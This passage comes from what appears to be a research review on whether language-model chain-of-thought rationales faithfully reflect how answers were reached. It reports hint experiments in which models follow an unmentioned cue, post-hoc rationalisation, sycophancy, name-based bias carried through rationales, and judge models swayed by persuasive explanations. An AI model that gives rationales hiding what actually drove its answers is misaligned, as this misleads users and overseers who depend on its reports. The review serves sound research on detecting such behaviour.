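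Suppose the first reader gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60, and a rationale about cold slowing decay raises the second reader's probability to 0.90. REV is then $\log(0.90/0.60)$, or 0.41. A rationale that only repeats the baseline would leave the probability at 0.60 and score 0. A rationale that pointed to a cupboard and lowered the probability to 0.30 would score −0.69.

Human judgements give REV some support. Chen and colleagues compared four sources of rationales on 230 ECQA questions, and REV ranked them in the same order as people did. LAS and RQ reversed the order of two sources. This is modest evidence, because REV scored those two almost equally, at 0.58 and 0.56.

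REV measures how much a rationale supports an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Chen and colleagues applied it to chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA on commonsense questions. The average scores were close, at 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) also point out in *RORA* that REV works only if the baseline leaves some doubt about the answer. The mushroom sentence leaves doubt because the reader sees neither the question nor the options and has to work out which words are the answer. But if the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the baseline "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already implies that the answer is "true", so even an excellent explanation can add very little.

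Jiang and colleagues also found that a "rationale" that merely repeated the question scored 0.436, higher than any REV score in their main comparisons. This is probably because the reader can use the question to tell which part of the baseline is the answer. In normal use, any reader would already have the question.

### Training a reader to ignore the leak

RORA keeps the question in view and tries to make the reader ignore words that leak the answer. The method has three steps:

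1. A small classifier learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The experimenters find the words that influence its predictions most across the whole dataset. They choose a weak classifier because it will tend to learn shortcuts, such as the word "True", and not the reasoning.
2. Another model rewrites those words once for each possible answer. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False" in one version. Most of the other words stay the same.
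3. The final reader trains on all the versions, with the correct answer as its target every time. A penalty pushes it towards a rule that works equally well on every version, so it should stop relying on words that change from one version to another.

Masking the words that leak the answer would still leave clues. For example, a gap before a main verb in English may suggest a missing "not", and Jiang and colleagues found that models could use this clue.

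The score is the average of $\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x)$. The first term comes from the retrained reader and the second from an ordinary reader that doesn't see the rationale. The table compares the measures on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions whose human rationales are lists of relevant facts. The answer alone is a sentence such as "The answer is True."

| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer alone |
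|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA without steps 1 to 3 | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Suppose a reader starts by giving the right answer a probability of 0.5. Without RORA's three steps, a sentence that only states the answer scores 0.673, which would raise the probability to $0.5 \times e^{0.673}$, or 0.98. With the steps, the same sentence scores 0.038 and raises the probability only to 0.52. The facts score 0.115 and raise it to 0.56. Adding the answer to the facts makes almost no difference, as expected if the reader has learned to ignore the leak.

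Every other measure in the table scores the answer alone, or a restatement of it, above the facts. RORA's scores also correlate better with people's ratings of how much new information each rationale provides (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV). On ECQA's questions, RORA scored ECQA's own rationales at 1.30, those from CoS-E at 0.398 and mere restatements at 0.325. The low score for CoS-E fits Sun and colleagues' finding that 88% of its rationales added no background knowledge.

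The size of a RORA score means little by itself. When Jiang and colleagues used a different model as the reader, the score for the StrategyQA facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. When they made the penalty in step 3 too strong, the reader ignored useful words as well, and every score fell towards zero.

Arithmetic would be a harder test than the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions in these experiments. In the pencil problem, replacing 370 wherever it appears might produce "408 minus 38 is 350", which hides the answer but makes the calculation wrong. Jiang and colleagues accept that content that leaks the answer is hard to separate completely from informative content.

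### Stopping before the answer appears

When a rationale has several steps, a simpler option is to show the reader only the part before the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, had three models write reasoning for four weaker models to read, for 12 writer-reader pairs. They cut each piece of reasoning into ten parts of similar length and showed the reader the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one condition the reader had to answer at once, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

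One set of problems came from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The readers solved 16% to 46% of these on their own, while the writers solved 70% to 84%. When given the complete reasoning, the readers came within 0.2 percentage points of the writers' accuracy on average. But complete reasoning normally includes the answer, so the readers might only have copied it.

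With forced answers, copying explains most of the improvement. In 94.5% of cases, the reader first answered correctly at or after the point where the reasoning stated the answer. For a given writer, the readers improved at nearly the same points, although they ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. If they had been calculating from the partial reasoning, the stronger readers should have succeeded earlier.

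When the readers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the answer appeared. Both percentages cover only problems that the writer solved and the reader eventually got right.

Cheng and colleagues counted the answer as leaked once the correct number appeared anywhere in the reasoning. An answer such as 12 could appear early in an unrelated calculation, which would make the leak seem earlier than it was. This would make the 94.5% too high and the 88.1% too low, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that readers can succeed before a leak.

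A bigger concern is that the 88.1% seems to include problems the reader could solve without help. Cheng and colleagues separately identified 494 cases in which the reader failed without any reasoning to read but succeeded once given some, before the answer appeared in it. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that excluding the problems solved without help would lower the share to a little over 80%.

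Some of the remaining successes may be luck, because the reader attempts each problem again every time it gets more text. Giving it the same number of attempts with reasoning from an unrelated problem would show how often it succeeds by luck. Luck is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because accuracy generally rose as the readers got more of the reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues also examined what the text contained in those 494 cases. In 235, it mainly set out an approach, such as treating a game about removing tokens as a search for losing positions. In 234, it already included concrete progress, such as a derived equation. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned these labels, which matched the researchers' judgement in 42 of 50 cases.

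Truncation tests usually force an answer, so they can underrate a plan. A plan can help a model a great deal if the model has room to carry it out, but hardly at all if it must give a number immediately. Bogdan and colleagues gave a similar reason for preferring resampling to forced answers. On AIME problems, a test that used only forced answers would make most of the reasoning before the answer look useless, even though other models could build on it.

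### Prior knowledge and partial answers

On the other two sets of problems, an early correct answer may not mean that the partial reasoning helped. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on knowledge. Even with forced answers, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the reasoning had stated the answer. Many of the readers probably knew the answer or guessed it from the options, since they already differed in accuracy before they saw any of the reasoning and ranked in much the same order as they saw more.

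The logic puzzles, from a collection called ZebraLogic, have multi-part answers. A puzzle might describe several houses and ask for the name, pet and favourite drink of each resident. A reader gets credit only if it fills in the whole table correctly. With forced answers, 40.1% of first correct answers came before the reasoning had stated the complete solution.

By the time readers first gave a correct forced answer, however, the text had already stated 82.8% of the table's entries on average. A reader that knows every resident's pet but one can often work out the last by elimination. With this *partial-answer leakage*, the reader still has a little reasoning to do, but much less than the original puzzle required.

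The rule for detecting a complete answer adds to the problem. Cheng and colleagues counted the solution as stated only if it appeared in one continuous statement, so their rule would miss a solution whose entries had all been given in separate places. Counting individual entries avoids this mistake.

When the readers could continue reasoning, they first succeeded after seeing 37.7% of the entries on average. They had to work out the rest, either from the clues in the puzzle or from the entries they had seen. This result is better evidence of useful partial reasoning than the 40.1%, although some readers may have solved some puzzles without help.

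For the pencil problem, counting entries would mean recording when the intermediate result 408 appears, as well as when the answer 370 does. A reader that has seen 408 has one operation left, while a reader that has seen only a plan to multiply and then subtract has two. Reporting the two cases separately would show how much of the calculation was already in the text.

### Comparing writers on answer-free text

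Reader tests can also compare the models that write the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They took the reasoning that had led to correct answers and gave portions of it to two small models, which could continue for up to 1,024 tokens. A writing model's *transfer utility* is the readers' average accuracy across all the portions they saw.

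Suppose readers are correct 20%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the time after seeing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning. The transfer utility is the mean of these accuracies, 0.50. But a writer could score close to 1 by stating the answer at the start of every solution, because its readers could copy it every time.

The answer-free version leaves out every portion in which the answer has already appeared. If the answer first appears in the last quarter of the reasoning, the score becomes the mean of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, or 0.33. The table gives both versions for four writers, with each writer's rank among the 12 in brackets. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

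| Writer | MATH, all text | MATH, answer-free | GPQA, all text | GPQA, answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.60 (1st) | 0.43 (6th) | 0.67 (2nd) | 0.45 (9th) |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 0.58 (2nd) | 0.58 (1st) | 0.67 (1st) | 0.66 (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 (3rd) | 0.51 (3rd) | 0.63 (3rd) | 0.59 (2nd) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.35 (11th) | 0.30 (12th) | 0.50 (9th) | 0.44 (12th) |

Removing the leaks changed Kimi's position the most, which suggests that readers of its rationales had often copied a leaked answer. The other writers moved by at most two places in the MATH ranking. Across all three subjects, the correlation between the rankings with and without the leaks was 0.81 (1 means identical rankings). It was lowest for GPQA, at 0.61. Leakage therefore greatly affected Kimi's ranking but did not produce the overall pattern.

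In a hand-checked sample from MATH, the program that looked for answers found only 74% of the statements that gave one, so some "answer-free" text still contained the answer. The answer-free score may also underrate writers that state their answers early, because it counts only their shortest portions, which would probably help a reader less anyway. It would be fairer to compare two writers at the same point in their reasoning, on problems where neither had yet stated the answer.

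Roytburg and colleagues also gave the readers reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy fell sharply, from 53% to 18.5% on MATH for the larger of the two readers. But the writers whose correct reasoning had helped most also tended to produce the most helpful incorrect reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.81. Copying the writer's final answer can't explain this, since that answer was wrong. Some writers may have mentioned the right answer before rejecting it, but their reasoning could also have contained sound early steps that the readers completed correctly.

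### Useful to a reader, unused by the writer

How much a rationale helps a reader depends only on the question, the text and the reader. Suppose two models write the same three steps for the pencil problem. One needs the steps to reach 370, while the other computes the answer without them and writes them anyway. The steps would help a reader equally in both cases, so no reader test could tell the two models apart.

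One system that Hase and colleagues tested generated each explanation after choosing its answer. On pairs of sentences from SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, its explanations had a LAS of 4.34 percentage points, compared with 4.31 for explanations written by people. The system's score is uncertain by about four points either way, and the system did much worse than people on commonsense questions. Still, its explanations could help a reader predict answers that they had played no part in producing. Cheng and colleagues likewise warn against treating successful transfer as evidence that reasoning is faithful.

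A low transfer utility score doesn't show that the writer didn't use its text, either. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 writers that Roytburg and colleagues tested, but it ranked 11th for transfer utility overall. It may omit steps that it can do without writing them down but weaker models can't, while still relying on the steps it does write. Levy and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a process adds 10 to every number it writes. The process would need its text to reach the answer, even though the text would mislead any other reader.

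Reader tests can still help interpret a deletion that changes the writer's answer. Suppose deleting step 1 changes the answer, and adding step 1 to the question helps other models reach 370. The step then contains an intermediate result that a model can calculate with, so the writer may well have used it that way. If the step helps no other model, the writer may depend on it in a way that others can't follow, or the deletion may have changed the answer merely by disrupting the text. A placebo deletion in the writer's own rationale would help distinguish these two explanations.

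## Can a persuasive rationale mislead even when the answer depends on it?

A rationale that played no part in producing an answer can still convince people and help another model reach the same answer. Deletion tests are fairly good at detecting such rationales. They help less when a rationale did produce the answer but omits what led the model to write it. Suppose the prompt for the pencil problem mentions that a professor thinks the answer is 360. The model writes "17 times 24 is 398", subtracts 38 and answers 360. The answer depends on the 398, but a reader could not tell from these steps that the professor's opinion led the model to write that number.

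### What readers find convincing

Hase and colleagues, who devised the leakage-adjusted score LAS, also asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. For each of 200 commonsense questions and 200 sentence pairs, the workers saw five unlabelled explanations, one from a person and four from different models. After a quality check, 902 ratings remained.

The strongest predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer to the reader model. Leakage added 0.21 points to a rating on the commonsense questions and 0.27 on the sentence pairs, apparently after controlling for how well the reader model did with the question alone and with the question and explanation together. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings.

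These effects are small. On the five-point scale, leaking explanations for commonsense questions had a raw average of 2.58, compared with 2.44 for the others. The workers weren't necessarily fooled, since a good explanation usually makes the answer obvious. Still, a high rating is poor evidence that an explanation does more than point to the answer.

### Judged and measured importance

Readers may also misjudge which steps affected the outcome. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared language models' judgements of importance with measurements. They had small Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems, then generated 50 continuations from each point in the reasoning. A step's *advantage* is

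$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$

where $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability once step $a$ is in place. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it moved the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction.

Similar sentences could have very different effects. In one geometry solution, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which changed nothing. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

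Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test were consequential, so finding them from the text was hard. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training the judges on measured examples helped, mostly on solutions with wrong answers. In those solutions, 55% to 60% of the trained judges' top 0.5% of picks were consequential, close to the achievable limit. In solutions with right answers, the figure was 8% to 16%, against a limit of 72%.

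The difference may be partly an artefact, because the Qwen models often produced a wrong answer suddenly in the last line, and a judge can learn to flag last lines without understanding the solution. For right answers, the more interesting case, little in the text indicated where the outcome was decided.

The judges may still have understood the mathematics. If a model always writes "17 times 24 is 408" when it solves the pencil problem, that step has an advantage of zero because the model was going to write it anyway, but a judge could reasonably call it essential to the solution. The judges were language models, so the results don't show how well people would do.

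### Explanations that win over model judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and the answers usually come with explanations. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how the explanations affect the grades. They gave 14 models a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They varied only the explanation. Of the 180 proposed answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

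| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The ordinary justification misled the judges almost as much as the chain of thought did, even though the generating model wrote it only after the answer. Deliberate persuasion, using 41 techniques such as threats, was no more effective on average than an ordinary justification.

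The explanations made judges more lenient rather than less able to tell right from wrong. Cai and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a standard method from psychology. If $W$ and $R$ are the rates at which a judge rejects wrong and right answers, then

- discriminability: $d' = z(W) - z(R)$
- criterion: $c = \frac{1}{2}[z(W) + z(R)]$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A lower $c$ means that the judge accepts answers more readily. Putting the average rates from the table into these formulas gives a $d'$ of 0.54 and a $c$ of −0.46 with no explanation, and 0.63 and −0.88 with a chain of thought. Cai and colleagues calculated the values judge by judge and found the same pattern, with a clear shift in $c$ and no clear change in $d'$.

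Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. Anyone who uses such a judge to catch errors would be much worse off than that small drop suggests.

The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text with no details about the question made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" when they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when they came with the generic text.

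Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so not every judge was susceptible. But being able to answer a question did not reliably protect judges. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly on their own, yet persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question first, helped on average but did little or nothing for some models.

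### People who cannot check the answer

Recent experiments on people give mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each group of participants saw a different kind of explanation, and participants could not verify the solution. Both reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct.

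In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants also had evidence to consult, and they often used it to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. That may account for the different results, though the tasks differed in other ways. Participants who said they relied more on the AI system also used its explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more.

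A deletion test can show these readers that a rationale had little effect on the model's answer, but it can't measure how much the rationale swayed them. Measuring that requires showing people the same answer with and without the rationale, as Cai and colleagues did with models.

### Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

In a hint experiment, the experimenter adds a hint to the prompt that favours a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the experimenter checks whether its rationale mentions the hint. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the hints influenced models without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time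 and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts these experiments and extends them to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Text hints moved the models to the suggested wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

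| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, which accepted any matching keyword and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of judges, gave 97.3% for the professor hint. The models evidently mentioned the professor in most cases, but Claude often judged that the reasoning did not present the professor's view as a reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

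Some of the answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and when a model finds two options about equally likely, any small change to the prompt can switch its answer. Reordering the options so that the wrong answer came first produced 186 switches to it. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also unrelated to the hint, and none of those rationales mentioned it, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Running each prompt many times would give a better estimate.

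By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies, so a user who sees only the reply would miss most of the acknowledgements. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that final replies are short and omit most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

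An unmentioned hint can affect the answer either directly or through the rationale.

Du and colleagues found a case in which a cue seemed to affect the answer mostly directly, rather than through the reasoning. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal stories in which readers overwhelmingly thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting otherwise. The model gave the answer the cue suggested 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the cue. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. The answer was usually settled before the reasoning began, and a deletion test would have a good chance of revealing this.

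Macar and colleagues found the other pattern. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model questions from MMLU, with and without a note such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They kept 40 questions on which the note made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

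They then cut each chain after every sentence, placed the opening part in a prompt without the professor's hint, and had the model continue it 100 times. The more of the original reasoning the prompt included, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint, so the hint may have made it less likely to reconsider.

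Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. On their account, the model reasons its way to the answer, but the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall. If so, deleting the reasoning would often change the answer, and an experimenter who ran only that test would conclude that the rationale was genuine.

Macar and colleagues chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, but a chain that ends in (B) will probably push a model towards (B) whether or not a hint produced it. Transplanting chains that reached (B) without a hint would have been a useful control, because it would have shown how much of the increase is specific to hinted reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that the text could lead the model to the wrong answer after the hint was removed.

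A model that depends more on its written steps may be easier to mislead through them. In the SLRC study, Basu and Chakraborty report that models more sensitive to the removal of a step were also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested by a user. Two problems weaken this evidence. Missing replies probably inflated the sensitivity scores of several models, and a less capable model may both depend on its steps and adopt users' suggestions simply because it is less confident in its answer. The result is still a reason not to treat high sensitivity as a sign of trustworthy reasoning.

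### Does leaving out a hint make a rationale unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments wrongly treat incomplete rationales as unfaithful. A short text can't list every influence on an answer, so a rationale may omit the hint and still accurately describe part of the process.

They first repeated the usual hint experiment on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the rationales did not mention it. They then applied other tests to those rationales. Replacing the whole rationale with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one type of hint. A test that makes the model unlearn individual steps found at least one influential step in at least half of the eligible rationales from Llama-3.2-3B.

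These results show that many of the answers depended on their rationales, but not necessarily on the reasoning in them, because replacing a whole rationale also removes any sentence that states the hinted answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 rationales per question, kept the $n$ that led to the hinted answer, and counted the $c$ that mentioned the hint. The probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen rationales mentions it is

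$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$

With 16 rationales, Gemma-3-4B scored nearly 0.9 for a professor hint, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that single rationales are often just incomplete. But the score would rise steeply with more rationales even if the model rarely mentioned the hint. If it mentions the hint in only 10% of its rationales, the chance of finding a mention among 16 is about $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 0.81, yet a person who reads one rationale has a 90% chance of seeing no mention.

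Their strongest evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which measures the two routes separately. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with a hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the rationales that the model writes for each. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

- direct effect $= p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$
- indirect effect $= p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$

In the example of the professor who favours 360, suppose the model answers 360 with probability 0.05 given the plain question and its usual rationale, 0.15 if the experimenter adds only the hint, and 0.65 if they swap in only the hinted rationale. The direct effect is then 0.10 and the indirect effect 0.60, so most of the hint's influence passes through the rationale.

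The professor hint had an indirect effect clearly different from zero in all three small models on all three datasets, even though the rationales didn't mention the hint. Its direct effect was sometimes larger than the indirect effect and sometimes smaller. When the answer appeared openly in metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. These results agree with the transplant experiment. However, a hinted rationale may also state the hinted answer, so some of the indirect effect could come from copying that answer.

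Zaman and Srivastava used a poor judge to detect mentions. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found just 31% of the real mentions. Their conclusions still held when they repeated the dots and unlearning tests on rationales that contained no hint words.

The disagreement is mostly about what a rationale is for. By the conditions that Barez and colleagues set, a rationale influenced by a hint can be causally relevant and still incomplete. That may be good enough for someone studying how a model does arithmetic, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model followed the evidence or the professor. Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the model ignored its written steps, but the omission can mislead readers even when the model did use them.

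### Rationales written towards a known answer

Sometimes the hidden influence is the correct answer. Developers often train models on worked solutions written by another model. If that model can't solve a problem, they commonly show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. The resulting text ends with the correct answer and can look like an ordinary solution.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested how training on solutions written with the answer already known affects a model. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to reach it. They kept only the correct solutions and trained a copy of the model on each set. On the MATH-500 test, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored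 95.1%, about the same as before training, and the copy trained on solutions written with it scored 78.9%. On harder competition problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively.

Their main clue to the cause is the *answer-first rate*, the share of solutions that state the final answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. The table also includes the solutions that the trained models later wrote for MATH-500 without being shown an answer.

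| | Answer hidden when writing the training solutions | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Training solutions | 26.6% | 47.4% |
| Trained model's own solutions | 36.5% | 48.7% |

The untrained model's rate was 38.7%, so training on solutions written towards an answer seems to have made the model give its answer early more often. The effect is smaller than the second row suggests, because the model trained on those solutions wrote about 29% more, so the first 20% of its reasoning covered more text. Among problems that all three models solved, the gap was 9.4 points, but it shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points when Lee and colleagues compared openings of equal length. An early answer also doesn't prove backwards reasoning, since more than a quarter of the ordinary training solutions had one.

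Seeing the answer did less harm than the instruction to work towards it. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the trained model scored 90.7%. Lee and colleagues then ran what amounts to a deletion test on the training data. From each of the 438 solutions that stated the answer early, they removed only the line where it first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text. The model trained on the edited solutions scored 88.8%, compared with 64.2% for the unedited ones and 94.0% for ordinary solutions to the same problems. Most of the damage therefore came from stating the answer explicitly and early, rather than from anything subtler in the surrounding reasoning.

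Telling the writer to hide the answer may not help much. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, had Qwen3-4B write reasoning for known answers to real users' requests. They measured how many distinctive words the reasoning shared with the answer, and how well the answer could be predicted from the reasoning. A third measure, *trajectory anchoring*, is the average drop in the model's uncertainty about each next token when it can see the answer:

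$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t}\left[H(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\right]$

Here $Q$ is the request, $A$ the answer, $R_{<t}$ the reasoning before token $t$, and $H$ the uncertainty. Reference texts set the scale for all three scores below, and a lower score means less dependence on the answer.

| Instruction to the writer | Shared words | Trajectory anchoring | Answer predictable from text |
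|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger warning to hide it | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Asking the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the shared words but tied its choice of tokens more closely to the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and then can't stop thinking of it. The scores show only that the text became more dependent on knowing the answer, not that the model was monitoring a forbidden answer. Having the model first outline the operations, without any values, lowered all three scores.

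A well-written solution of this kind is difficult for deletion tests. A model that has seen 370 might write all three steps of the pencil rationale exactly as a model that worked them out would. If an experimenter gives both texts to the same model with the same question, every deletion will have the same effect on each, because the texts are identical. They differ only in how they were produced, and an experimenter can investigate that only by changing what the model saw before writing the rationale.

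### What a deletion test can detect

The professor who favours 360 illustrates the different cases.

| What happened | Effect of deleting or correcting the steps | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model took 360 from the professor and added steps that had no effect | The answer probably stays at 360 | The deletion test itself, followed by a run without the professor |
| The professor's view led the model to write 398, and it calculated 360 from that | The answer changes, so the rationale looks genuine | Comparing rationales written with and without the professor |
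| A reader believes 360 because the steps sound convincing | It doesn't measure the reader's belief | Showing readers the answer with and without the steps |

The first row assumes that the model can't replace the deleted steps and that no answer line is left to confuse the result. In the second row, a resampling test can at least locate where the model went wrong. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) flags a sentence as committing the model to a user's incorrect suggestion if resampling without it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than a set amount. Removing "17 times 24 is 398" might well do this. However, the experimenter needs to know the correct answer. The test also shows only that the sentence made a correct answer less likely, not that the professor prompted the sentence.

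The experimenter can trace the harm back to the professor only if they already suspect the professor. This is easy in hint experiments because the experimenter planted the hint. Macar and colleagues also studied a more realistic influence. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an information technology job, and changed only the name on each résumé to suggest a different gender and ethnicity.

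Some statements in the rationales, such as a remark that a previous job had been more senior, strongly affected the model's decision about a résumé. A deletion test on one rationale could correctly identify such a remark as a reason for rejection. But the model made some influential remarks more often for one name than for another. In a statistical analysis comparing Black female and White male names, differences in which remarks appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although the effect through the remarks was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Each rationale could therefore give a reason that did influence the decision, and a reader would see the bias only by comparing many rationales across names.

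## Do deletion tests agree with other evidence about how the model reached its answer?

Experimenters usually have nothing to check a deletion test's score against, because nobody knows how the model reached its answer. Hint experiments are a partial exception, because experimenters know at least one thing that influenced the answer.

Researchers can check a deletion test by constructing cases in which they already know why the model gave its answer. They can also change the model's internal calculations and compare the effects with those of editing the text.

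### Models with a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, constructed pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. One question asks whether Rihanna is a singer. They tell one copy of a model that she is a researcher and another copy that she is a lawyer, so both should answer no. They write an explanation to match each copy, then score both explanations on the same copy. A good faithfulness test should give the matching explanation the higher score. The share of pairs in which it does is the test's *causal diagnosticity*:

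$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[F(u_i) > F(v_i)]$

Here $F$ is the score, $u_i$ is the matching explanation, $v_i$ is the other explanation, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. A test that scored explanations at random would get 0.5 if it never gave both the same score.

They examined seven kinds of test on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and multistep questions. None scored significantly above chance (0.5) on every task with both main models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above chance in all eight combinations of task and model, but the difference was significant in only five. On the multistep questions, no test was significantly better than chance with either model.

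Filler replacement, which swaps the whole explanation for dots, gave especially unstable results. All the scores below are for the fact-checking task.

| Model and set-up | Diagnosticity of filler replacement |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, new fact in the prompt, prepared explanations | 0.824 |
| The same, but the model writes the explanations | 0.475 |
| The same as the top row, but with the new fact edited into the weights | 0.459 |
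| Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions | 0.299 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.280 |

An uninformative test would score about 0.5, so Gemma's 0.280 means that the wrong explanation usually got the higher score. This may be because the score ignores whether confidence rises or falls. If the prompt calls Rihanna a researcher, an explanation that calls her a lawyer contradicts the prompt and may affect the model's confidence more than one that repeats it, so replacing the contradictory sentence could produce the larger change.

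The design also puts deletion tests at a disadvantage. The new fact stays in the prompt, so the model can still answer "no" after the explanation is deleted. Both explanations in a pair also give away the answer. For example, one prepared explanation reads "Joe Biden is a researcher, not the president of the United States". Deleting either explanation removes the same leaked "no", so the effect of losing it can't help distinguish the two.

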